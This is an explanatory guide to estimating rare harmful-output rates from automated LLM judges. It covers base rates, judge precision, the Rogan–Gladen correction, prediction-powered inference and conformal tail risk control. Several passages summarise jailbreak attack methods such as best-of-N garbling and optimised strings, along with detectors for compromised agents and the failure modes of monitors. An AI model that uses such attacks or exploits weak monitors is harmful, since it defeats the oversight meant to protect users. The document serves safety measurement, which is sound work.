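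A classifier's score usually reflects the model's confidence that an output is harmful, not how severe the harm would be. An obvious insult can therefore score higher than a subtly worded recipe for poison, so a cut-off on the score isn't a severity threshold. To count only catastrophes, the evaluator needs either a rubric that grades severity or training labels that mark only catastrophes as positive.

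### What rare failures do to a good judge

A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a *specificity* of 99%, meaning that it leaves 99% of harmless outputs unflagged, sounds trustworthy. If the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, this is what it does with 10 million outputs:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 100,089 | 9,899,911 | 10,000,000 |

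The judge flags about 1% of outputs, but only about 1 in 1,100 flagged outputs is a real failure. Reporting the flagged share as the failure rate would overstate the true rate by a factor of about 1,000.

Comparisons between systems also become less reliable. A second system with ten times as many failures would have a flagged share of 1.009% instead of 1.001%. If its writing style lowered the judge's specificity from 99% to 98.9%, the flagged share would rise by another 0.1 percentage points, more than ten times the effect of the extra failures.

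With sensitivity $s$, specificity $c$ and true rate $\pi$, the share of flags that are right is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

True flags equal false ones when the two terms in the denominator are equal. Here that requires

$$1-c = \frac{0.9 \times 0.00001}{0.99999} \approx 0.000009$$

which is a specificity of about 99.9991%, or nine false flags per million harmless outputs. Better sensitivity would barely help, since a judge that caught every harmful output would have 100 true flags instead of 90, still among 99,999 false ones.

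In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) writes the condition as a ratio. For at least half the flags to be right, sensitivity divided by the false-flag rate must be at least $(1-\pi)/\pi$. In the example, the required ratio is 99,999 and the judge's is 90. Pollanen was writing about tools that predict which US defendants will commit violence before trial. About 3% do, so the required ratio is 32, and existing tools achieve roughly 2 to 6.

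Pollanen also proves that rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves sensitivity and specificity unchanged, because the same cases lie above the matching cut-off. Such rescaling can be useful, for example by making a score of 0.9 mean a 90% chance of harm, but it can't separate harmful outputs from harmless ones any better. A stricter cut-off can raise the ratio, but it usually lowers sensitivity.

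It is also hard to prove that a judge is specific enough. If an event doesn't occur in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about $3/n$. To show in this way that the judge wrongly flags no more than nine harmless outputs per million, people would have to confirm that about 333,000 outputs were harmless, and the judge would have to pass all of them.

This problem doesn't show up in most published tests because so many of their cases are harmful. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. They then calculated how their own detectors would perform if only 2% of sessions were attacks. One had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that a random attack outscores a random harmless session 87.9% of the time, yet only 7.6% of the sessions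 it flagged at its cut-off would be attacks. The same error rates imply that this share would be about 80% if half of all sessions were attacks, and about 1 in 25,000 if 1 in 100,000 were.

The 7.6% figure also depends on the mix of harmless cases. Abbasi and colleagues' data include ordinary sessions and harmless ones designed to be difficult, and changing the proportions of the two produced figures from 3.9% to 11.7%.

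Recent general-purpose models have similar difficulties. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can tell from an agent's innocent-looking early steps that it will go on to do something unethical. The paper assumes that 8% of cases are bad, based on the share of malicious requests among real users' queries. At that rate, 65% of the flags from Gemma3-27B, an open model, would be wrong, although it missed only 14% of the bad cases. GPT-5.4 raised no false flags but missed 31%. No model in the main comparison met the paper's fairly lenient standard of missing at most 25% of bad cases with at least 70% of flags right.

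GPT-5.4's lack of false flags is less reassuring for rarer failures. The benchmark has 1,000 cases in total, and even with no false flags in 1,000 harmless cases, the false-flag rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If failures were as rare as 1 in 100,000, that rate could produce more than 400 false flags for every true one.

### Why headline agreement misleads

Evaluators usually vouch for a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. Lee and colleagues had two experts label 100 counselling exchanges as harmful or not, without seeing the judge's verdicts. After they excluded neutral answers, the judge agreed with one expert on 86.8% of exchanges and with the other on 80.0%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 and 0.39. (On the experts' combined labels, agreement was 77.9% and kappa 0.34.)

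The percentages they report for the first expert correspond to these counts:

| | Expert says harmful | Expert says not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged | 75 | 5 |
| Judge passed | 7 | 4 |

The expert called 82 of the 91 exchanges harmful, so a judge that flagged every exchange would have agreed with the expert 90% of the time, more often than the real judge did. The real judge also wrongly flagged five of the nine harmless exchanges. Specificity matters most when failures are rare, but nine cases are too few to estimate it.

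In ordinary use, harmless outputs far outnumber harmful ones. If 1 output in 100,000 is harmful, a classifier that never flags anything agrees with people 99.999% of the time.

An automated evaluator's rate of agreement with human labels can change with the mix of cases, even if the evaluator stays the same. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which measures how often people can trick models into giving dangerous help, the evaluator agreed with human labels on 89.0% of 600 examples. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. These figures imply that about 41% of the examples were harmful. If only 1% had been harmful, the same error rates would have given 97.5% agreement, although the evaluator would still have missed almost a quarter of the harmful answers.

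Error rates can also mislead when they use the wrong denominator. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7% for its judge. The 9.6% is 26 missed harmful answers divided by all 270 answers in the check, including the harmless ones, and the 3.7% matches 10 false flags divided by the same 270. The reported precision of 94.4% implies that roughly 195 of the answers were harmful and 75 were harmless. The judge therefore missed about 13% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless ones. An evaluator who read the 3.7% as the share of harmless answers wrongly flagged would expect less than a third of the false flags the judge produces.

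### False flags that look like successful attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests judges in what is probably their most common use, measuring how often attacks get past a model's refusals. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and used five attack methods to put them to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The simplest method sent the unchanged request many times. Two others added an optimised string of characters, and one of these used a judge's score to guide the search. In the fourth, a second language model repeatedly rewrote the request. The last, best-of-N, sent up to 10,000 randomly garbled versions and kept the answer that looked most harmful.

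StrongREJECT scored all the answers, and people labelled only those that scored above 0.5. The researchers then compared the human labels with the outputs of four other automated judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3.

The paper gives the number of labels as 6,642 in most places and 6,442 in one. The larger number is the sum of the 2,370 labels the researchers made themselves and the 4,272 they got through a labelling company. The paper also appears to swap two percentages, listing 78% of the answers as harmful and 22% as harmless. People rated 1,437 of the 6,642 answers harmful, or 22%, so nearly four in five of the StrongREJECT flags they checked were wrong.

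To compare judges across attacks and models, the researchers cut the data down to 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so that guessing would score 50%. When the request was sent unchanged, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of answers from the larger Gemma model. The hardest attack to judge differed between models. A better cut-off would not have solved the problem, because JailJudge's AUROC on answers from Llama-3.1-8B ranged from only 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance.

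Accuracy also varied with the topic. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the text, or 53% according to a figure caption, and it rose to 70% when the researchers kept only the 41 requests that the judges handled best. Some of that gain is probably luck, because the researchers appear to have used the same labels to pick the requests and to measure the improvement. Dropping the other 59 requests would also change what the test measures, since a request can be hard to judge and still dangerous.

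"Coin flip" is a fair description of these judges only on answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. Most answers to harmful requests are plain refusals, which are much easier to judge and which StrongREJECT had mostly filtered out. The study also provides little evidence about misses, because nobody labelled the harmful answers that StrongREJECT failed to flag. The human scale runs from refusal to full compliance, so an answer with useless instructions could get the top score for harm.

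Even so, flagged answers determine an attack's reported success rate. Evaluators commonly count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its answers, so an attack with more attempts has more chances of a false flag. A judge that wrongly flags only 1 harmless answer in 10,000 will probably flag at least one of 10,000 harmless answers to a request. False flags can affect any count of this kind, including those in Angell and colleagues' tests with 10,000 answers per request.

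The researchers corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision for that attack. In one comparison, this moved best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least. The correction can only lower a rate, because it removes false flags without adding back successes the judge missed. The researchers also recommend collecting several flagged answers per request before declaring success. If 22% of flags are right and the errors are independent, ten flagged answers have a 92% chance of including at least one real success. Independence is doubtful, though, because the judge may well make the same error on all ten.

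All four judges are fairly old. Stronger models may do better, but each one needs checking, because newer models aren't always better judges. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 93% of 200 answers, while the much newer Claude Sonnet 5 agreed on 82%.

### A gate that flagged nothing

An automated check can also report no failures where people find many. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. After each test conversation, a language model scored the agent and a separate gate marked the conversation as a pass or a fail. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate failed none, but an analyst who read the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects.

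The main cause was that the gate failed a conversation only if the software crashed, returned no reply or broke a fixed rule, regardless of the quality scores. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate passed all 220. In an earlier set, the gate failed 121 conversations, all because the agent had returned no reply.

The judge's rubric was also too narrow. Its three categories were whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised the service. Of 30 recurring problems that people confirmed across several batches, 15 fit none of these categories, including losing track of the order, ignoring a safeguard and mishandling an allergy. Of the 125 notes, 114 described trouble with the order or the step where the customer confirms it, and the judge classified 113 of these under brand voice. In one scenario, the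 customer mentions a dairy allergy just before confirming an order, and the judge classified that under brand voice too.

Zhang and colleagues call this low judge recall (another name for sensitivity), but most of it is a failure of the system around the judge. The judge's notes suggest that it detected many problems, though they may also include many false alarms. It wrote notes on 57% of conversations, whereas two people who separately read a sample of 80 found defects in 15 (19%) and 9 (11%). If the company had simply connected the notes to the gate, the gate might have gone from catching nothing to failing far too many conversations.

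The evidence comes from a single agent at a single company, and only one analyst reviewed the batch with 23 defects. The conversations were computer-generated and contained a higher share of complicated situations than real customers would produce. The "one in five" in the title comes mainly from another batch, where the gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems, a result compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 55%. But the wiring fault doesn't depend on sample size, and anyone who saw only the gate's 0% could not have distinguished the fault from a flawless agent.

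### Checks before trusting a judge

The first check is whether the judge catches severe cases. A judge that does well on average can still do poorly on the most dangerous topics. The evaluator in *AI Security Leaderboard* missed 11.4% of the harmful answers about cyberattacks but 33% of those about biology. Test cases can come from the outcomes that the human panel rated above the severity threshold. If there are too few, people can write more, although invented cases may be easier to spot than real ones. Fifty cases are enough to identify a bad judge but not to certify a good one, since a judge that catches 45 of 50 could have a sensitivity anywhere from about 79% to 96%. The severe cases should go through the whole process, up to the reported rate. At the coffee company, a single planted allergy failure would have shown that the gate was disconnected.

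The judge also needs testing on outputs from the system whose failure rate the evaluator wants to estimate. Abbasi and colleagues built one kind of detector that had an AUROC of 0.996 when they trained and tested it on AgentDojo, a collection of recorded agent runs, but did no better than chance on AgentDojo when they trained it on a different collection.

A modest change to a system can alter the judge's error rate enough to distort a comparison. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compares the same agents with and without memory of earlier tasks, and a human annotator checked the judge on 855 pairs of responses. The judge caught nearly every unsafe response in both conditions, but it wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe responses without memory and 16.5% of those with it. Memory raised the share of unsafe responses from 10% to 21% by the human labels and from 13% to 34% by the judge's,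 so almost half of the apparent increase came from the judge. An evaluator should therefore fix the cut-off beforehand and repeat the human check for each system in a comparison and after each substantial update.

Finally, people should read a random sample of the answers the judge passed. Many evaluators read only the flagged answers, which can't reveal the unsafe ones the judge missed. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, people read 100 answers that GPT-4o-mini had flagged and 100 that it had passed. Only 1 of the flagged answers was safe, but 13 of the passed ones were unsafe. The paper calls the resulting harm rates mild underestimates, which is true if the judge flags a large share of answers. If it flags only 5%, and 13% of the rest are unsafe, the true rate is about 17%. Other judges err in the opposite direction. The one in *Blind Refusal* (2026) overreported harm, but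 in a check of 200 cases, the reviewers' consensus matched its judgment every time it found no harm.

For very rare failures, a clean sample of passed outputs is weak evidence that the judge catches them. If people read 300 passed outputs and find nothing harmful, the rate of harmful outputs among those passed is probably below 1%, which rules out a blind spot as large as GPT-4o-mini's. But if the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, a judge that missed every failure would still produce a clean sample of 300 about 99.7% of the time. It helps to also read some outputs that scored just below the cut-off, where misses are more likely, and to keep them separate from the random sample so they don't inflate the estimated rate of misses.

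## Correcting the measured rate with a small human-labelled sample

An evaluator who knows how often a judge errs can use algebra to correct the share of outputs the judge flags. The error rates come from a calibration sample, a set of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. This correction works well for common failures, but for rare ones it usually can't distinguish the true rate from zero, and evaluators can often learn more by using the same human labels differently.

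### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

The outputs a judge flags are a mixture of real failures and harmless outputs flagged by mistake. With a true failure rate of $\pi$, sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$, the flagged share $f$ is on average

$$f = s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{f + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges. The numerator is the share of all outputs that the judge flags minus its false-flag rate, which is the share of harmless outputs it flags. The denominator, called *Youden's J*, is the share of harmful outputs it flags minus the same false-flag rate. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A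 gate that flags nothing, like the one at the Singapore coffee company, has a J of 0, so no correction can recover the rate of harmful outputs from its results.

Suppose a judge flags 1.01% of a million outputs. Its sensitivity is 90%, and it wrongly flagged 10 of 1,000 outputs that people had confirmed were harmless, so its estimated specificity is 99%. The corrected rate is

$$\hat\pi = \frac{0.0101 + 0.99 - 1}{0.9 + 0.99 - 1} = \frac{0.0001}{0.89} \approx 0.011\%$$

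This is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, one of which comes from only ten false flags. With 8 false flags instead of 10, the corrected rate would be 0.24%, and with 12 it would be −0.21%. The standard error of the false-flag rate is $\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99/1{,}000}$, or 0.31 percentage points. The 95% margin is about 0.62 points, or 0.69 after dividing by J. Uncertainty in specificity alone gives the failure rate a 95% range from below zero to about 0.7%, which is more than 60 times the estimate.

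More labels shrink the margin slowly. To know the false-flag rate to within 0.001 percentage points, roughly a tenth of the estimated failure rate, people would have to label

$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99}{0.00001^2} \approx 380 \text{ million}$$

harmless outputs. Even then, a million judged outputs would be too few. They would contain about 10,000 false flags, give or take 100, and the judge caught only about 100 real failures.

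Lee and colleagues combine the sources of error in one variance formula. With $n$ judged outputs and a calibration sample of $m_0$ harmless and $m_1$ harmful ones, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\pi) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\frac{c(1-c)}{m_0} + \pi^2\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right]$$

When $\pi$ is tiny, the last term almost vanishes, so nearly all the calibration labels should go to harmless outputs. For the judge above, Lee and colleagues' rule of thumb gives a split of 31 harmless outputs per harmful one. But the rule assumes a nearly perfect judge, whose flagged share is close to the true rate, and here the two differ by a factor of 90. Minimising the variance formula directly gives a ratio of about 3,000 to 1. An evaluator would still want a few dozen harmful outputs, to check that the judge doesn't miss something severe.

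People could also ignore the judge and read 1,000 outputs chosen at random. They would probably find no failures, which would put the upper limit on the rate at about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. That is lower than the 0.7% limit from the correction.

Lee and colleagues calculate when using the judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone, assuming it can label unlimited outputs for free. If its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the corrected estimate is more precise only for rates between about 17% and 83%. If both are 99%, the range is about 1% to 99%. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer, human labels alone gave a more precise estimate than any of the seven judges they tried. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge gave a more precise estimate than human labels alone.

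The correction uses separate error rates for harmful and harmless outputs, so the calibration sample doesn't need the same mix of the two as real use. This helps when failures are rare, because an evaluator can fill half the sample with failures from deliberate attacks, provided the judge misses those about as often as it misses failures in ordinary use.

### Reading the flags and sampling the rest

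The Rogan–Gladen formula subtracts an estimated number of false flags. People can remove the actual false flags by reading them. If the judge flags $N_F$ of $N$ outputs and passes the other $N_P$, and people find $h_F$ failures in $n_F$ flagged outputs and $h_P$ in $n_P$ passed ones, both chosen at random, then

$$\hat\pi = \frac{N_F}{N}\cdot\frac{h_F}{n_F} + \frac{N_P}{N}\cdot\frac{h_P}{n_P}$$

In the example, the judge flagged 10,100 of the million outputs. If people read all of these and confirm 101 failures, the first term is 0.0101%, with no sampling error for this set of outputs, and the calculation no longer uses the judge's specificity.

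Failures that the judge missed are now the main source of uncertainty. If people read 3,000 of the 989,900 passed outputs and find no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate among passed outputs is about 0.1%. That would mean up to about 990 missed failures on top of the 101 known ones, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.010% to 0.109%. If they found one failure in the 3,000, the estimate would be about 330 missed failures and an overall rate of 0.043%. Lowering the bound to 0.001% would require reading 300,000 passed outputs without finding a failure, which is a lot of reading but less than a thousandth of 380 million.

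These bounds depend entirely on random selection. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes what the labels establish alone from what the sampling design adds. Alone, 3,000 harmless labels give no information about the other 986,900 passed outputs, so up to 99.7% of passed outputs could be failures. An evaluator who picked the 3,000 because they were short or easy to read has no better bound.

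Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used this two-part sampling in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* to check language-model scanners that look for flaws in tests of AI agents, such as answers left where the agent can find them. They aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark, and weighted each one by the number of transcripts it represented.

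People reviewed 333 of 1,081 transcripts for leaked answers, and the GPT-5.4 scanner's estimated sensitivity was 70% (95% interval 58% to 84%). For broken tools, which were apparently rarer, it was 74% (42% to 100%).

Mohl and colleagues suggest that a usable estimate of sensitivity needs about 100 confirmed violations. Finding that many means screening around 1,000 transcripts if 10% contain a violation, or a million if 1 in 10,000 do. Their reviewers could see the scanners' verdicts on the final test set, which may have biased the human grades towards those verdicts and made the scanners look better than they were.

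The judge's scores can help people find missed failures. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) describes sampling only the failures as the ideal. That would require already knowing which outputs fail, but the scores are a rough substitute for that knowledge. The evaluator divides the outputs into bands by score, has people label a random sample from each band, and averages the bands' failure rates, weighting each by the band's share of all outputs.

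*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) explains that the scores then determine only which outputs people read, while the averages are calculated from human labels alone. Uninformative scores therefore waste labels but don't bias the estimate.

Suppose the judge missed 11 failures, and 10 of them are among the 10,000 passed outputs that scored just below the cut-off. If people read a random 3,000 of all the passed outputs, they would have about a 3% chance of finding any of the 11. If they read a random 2,000 of those 10,000, they would have an 89% chance of finding at least one.

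Sampling by score leaves only 1,000 readings for the other 979,900 outputs. If people find no failures in those readings, the upper bound on the failure rate in that low-scoring band is 0.3% instead of 0.1%. Sampling by score is good at finding near misses, but it makes it harder to rule out failures that the judge confidently scored as harmless. An evaluator who suspects such failures should keep most of the readings in the low-scoring band.

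### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) takes the judge's flagged share and subtracts the judge's average error in a calibration sample of $m$ outputs:

$$\hat\pi_{\text{PPI}} = f - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j)$$

Here $Y_j$ is 1 if people call output $j$ harmful and 0 otherwise, and $\hat Y_j$ is the judge's label in the same form. A refinement called PPI++ lets the evaluator choose how much weight to give the judge:

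$$\hat\pi_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar Y + \lambda\,(f - f_{\text{cal}})$$

$\bar Y$ is the share of the calibration sample that people call harmful, and $f_{\text{cal}}$ is the share that the judge flags. If the calibration sample happens to under-represent flagged outputs, it probably under-represents failures too, so the second term raises the estimate. With $\lambda = 0$ the estimate uses only the human labels, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is ordinary PPI.

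Both versions assume that the calibration sample is a random draw from the outputs whose failure rate the evaluator wants. If the evaluator uses 500 harmful and 500 harmless outputs instead, the judge in the example flags 455 of them, while people call 500 harmful. Because the judge flags too few outputs in this sample, PPI adds 4.5 percentage points, for an estimate of 5.5%, about 500 times the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the right answer with the same sample.

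With a random sample, PPI is usually better than Rogan–Gladen. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has lower variance in large samples for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. With the best $\lambda$, PPI++ has the lowest variance possible without further assumptions.

Another comparison of the methods used Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 10% of the votes for calibration. The 90% intervals for the win rate were on average 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen. Because a win rate must lie between 0 and 1, an interval 0.96 wide is close to useless.

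The win rates in that comparison were all near 50%, and Chen, Lu and colleagues simulated no rate below 10%. For rare failures, PPI++ gains very little from the judge. If the number of judged outputs is very large, the best weight is

$$\lambda = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)J}{f(1-f)}$$

which is about 0.01 in the example. The variance is then only 0.9% lower than with human labels alone, so a practically unlimited supply of judge labels is worth about nine extra human labels per thousand. PPI++ still beats Rogan–Gladen here, because it gives an uninformative judge almost no weight. Rogan–Gladen is the one to use when the human labels come from a sample with extra failures and the evaluator can't say how likely each output was to enter it.

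### Setting limits on how bad the judge can be

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, restrict the judge's possible error rates to try to estimate the failure rate more precisely from a small number of labels. Their method treats the failure rate, the sensitivity and the false-flag rate as three unknowns, and finds the values that make the observed human and judge labels most probable. Without restrictions, this is ordinary maximum likelihood, which has the same large-sample variance as PPI++. The restricted version requires the sensitivity and the false-flag rate to each fall within a range. Shen and colleagues use 75% credible intervals calculated from the human labels, so each rate has a 75% probability of lying in its range if all values were equally likely beforehand.

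Like PPI++, this *constrained likelihood* method assumes that the labelled outputs come from the same population as the rest. It also assumes that the ranges contain the judge's true error rates, or come close. A correct range makes the estimate less variable, but a wrong one introduces a bias that more data won't remove if the range stays fixed. The method therefore works best when labels are scarce. If the ranges are wrong, the unrestricted version becomes more accurate as labels accumulate.

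Shen and colleagues tested the method on comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset and on answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, to prompts from the SafeRLHF safety dataset. Its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods. Fitting the model separately in bands of judge confidence reduced the error by up to about 23% on Jigsaw and 30% on SafeRLHF. Because this error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more labels, and a 30% reduction to about 43% more. Shen and colleagues leave Rogan–Gladen out of their main charts because it is one of the weaker methods.

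When failures are rare, the range for the false-flag rate matters far more than the range for sensitivity. Shen and colleagues show that a small error in the assumed false-flag rate causes $(1-\pi)/\pi$ times as much bias as an equal error in the assumed sensitivity, where $\pi$ is the failure rate. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, this ratio is about 10,000.

In the example with 10 false flags in 1,000 harmless outputs, the 75% range for the false-flag rate is 0.73% to 1.48%. That range alone allows any failure rate from zero to about 0.3%. A narrower range would give a more precise estimate of the failure rate, but the evaluator would need a good reason to use it. Assuming a false-flag rate of 0.9% when it is really 1% would raise the estimated failure rate from 0.011% to about 0.12%.

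### Why one calibration sample may not serve two systems

Human labels are expensive, so an evaluator may want to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every system. Rogan–Gladen permits this if each of these rates is the same for every system. PPI++ normally needs a new human-labelled sample for each system.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes two imaginary systems that are equally safe, because attacks on each succeed half the time. The judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each system, yet the average attack success rates based on its labels are 46% for system A and 60% for system B. The sensitivities and false-flag rates below follow from those figures, and the last two rows apply the Rogan–Gladen formula.

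| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate of attacks | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's false-flag rate | 16% | 30% |
| Share the judge flags | 46% | 60% |
| Corrected with the system's own error rates | 50% | 50% |
| Corrected with system A's error rates | 50% | 73% |

Reusing system A's error rates is worse than leaving the comparison uncorrected. The false gap grows from 14 to 23 percentage points because the formula divides it by J, which is 0.6 here.

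Judges' error rates differ between real systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models. When failures are rare, a slight difference in the false-flag rate between two systems can outweigh a tenfold difference in their true failure rates, and applying the same correction to both doesn't remove that distortion.

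In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), a shared correction reversed a real comparison. Two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. Fiedler then had two other models judge the answers and estimated Gemma 3's lead from their verdicts, with these results in percentage points (95% intervals in brackets):

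| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

With shared calibration, both judges put Gemma 3 far behind, and the intervals excluded both the true lead and a tie. Separate calibration removed the false confidence, but the Rogan–Gladen intervals became too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead about threefold. The judges were poor at grading Gemma 3's answers, where J was only 0.09 for Mistral Large and 0.18 for Gemma 4, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's answers. The judges were grading correctness rather than harm,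 but the same algebra applies.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, along with the difference between them and its confidence interval. A clear difference, as in biology, is a warning against shared calibration, but finding no clear difference is only weak reassurance. On maths questions, the judges' J did not differ detectably between the models and Gemma 3's true lead was 0.3 points, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 and 5.7 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero.

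Chouldechova and colleagues' example is starker, since J is exactly 0.6 for both systems. Evaluators therefore need to compare the systems' sensitivity and specificity directly, and Fiedler also wants them to report both. That comparison requires human labels from every system, which removes much of the expected saving.

### Using human ratings to control the worst outcomes

The labels in the methods above are yes or no, and the aim is to estimate a rate. *Conformal tail risk control*, which Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, uses graded human ratings to filter a system's responses until the CVaR, the average harm in the worst share of outcomes, is below a target. It works as follows:

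1. Sample prompts from the intended use and generate several candidate responses to each. Have a machine score every candidate for harm, and have people rate every candidate too.
2. Choose a trial cut-off and keep only the candidates whose machine score is below it.
3. For each prompt, record the worst human rating among the candidates that remain. If none remain, the system declines to answer and the rating is 0.
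4. Calculate the CVaR of these worst ratings across all $n$ prompts and add a margin for sampling error. This gives an upper confidence bound of $\widehat{\text{CVaR}} + z\hat\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\hat\sigma$ measures how variable the estimate is and $z$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence.
5. Repeat this for a series of cut-offs, from strictest to loosest. Use the last cut-off before the bound first exceeds the target.

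If the target is 0.25 and the bounds at cut-offs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 are 0.09, 0.16, 0.23 and 0.31, the chosen cut-off is 0.3. For each new prompt, the system then generates responses until one has a machine score below 0.3, and shows that one to the user without further human rating.

Using the worst human rating is cautious, because the user sees only one of the remaining candidates. It also guarantees that CVaR never falls as the cut-off loosens, which the method's proof requires. The machine scores don't have to agree with the human ratings, but if they agree poorly, the cut-off will be strict and the system will have to generate more responses or decline more often.

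Chen, Shen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for measuring how readily models produce toxic text. They generated 40 responses to each prompt with LLaMA 2 7B, an older open model, and filtered out poor and repetitive responses.

Detoxify, an existing toxicity classifier, rated these responses in place of human raters. The machine scores came from versions of Detoxify retrained on skewed data. The rank correlations between the two sets of scores were 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78.

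The researchers chose the cut-off on 60% of the prompts and tested it on the rest, with targets from 0.15 to 0.35. The average CVaR stayed within the target for the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of prompts. Two other, more cautious ways of calculating the bound also met the targets, but they required the system to generate more responses per prompt. The system needed fewer responses when the machine scores agreed better with the stand-in for human ratings.

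These results support the mathematics, but they don't show how well the method works with real raters, who disagree and change their minds. The proof assumes that the human rating is the true harm, so the target applies only to harm as those raters judge it. The guarantee also holds only for new prompts from the same population as the rated ones, so it doesn't cover a user who searches for prompts that defeat the filter.

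The paper's main theorem is asymptotic, although the paper claims "finite-sample guarantees" in its introduction. Theorem 3.3 establishes that the probability of meeting the target is at least 95% in the limit as the number of rated prompts grows, but it doesn't give the probability for 500 prompts or 5,000. The two more cautious bounds are valid at any sample size, so an evaluator who needs a firm guarantee should use one of them and accept a more cautious result. Theorem 3.3 also assumes that ratings vary continuously, but people usually rate in steps, and every prompt the system declines gets exactly 0.

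A limit on CVaR also limits the failure rate, though not tightly. If ratings run from 0 to 1 and the worst 10% of prompts average at most 0.25, no more than half of those prompts can exceed a severity threshold of 0.5, so the failure rate is at most 5%. To establish a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 with the same threshold, an evaluator could show that the worst 0.1% of prompts average at most 0.05. With 6,000 rated prompts, as in the experiment, that average would be taken over only six prompts, far too few for the normal approximation used for the margin in step 4.

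## What to do when cost proxies disagree

Two equally careful evaluators can report failure rates for the same outputs that differ by a factor of three, because they used different judges or only because they worded a judge's instructions differently. Averaging the two rates works well if they differ only because the judges make random errors. If the judges use different thresholds or definitions of harm, the average is not the failure rate under any standard that anyone holds.

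### One judge, twelve wordings

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, measured how much the wording of the judge's prompt matters when the judge stays the same. Six models each answered the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every answer under twelve different prompts. All twelve defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. Half told the judge to split the answer into claims and assess each one, and the other half asked for a single overall verdict. Half of each group also gave the judge the role of an experienced expert. Each of the four combinations had three paraphrases.

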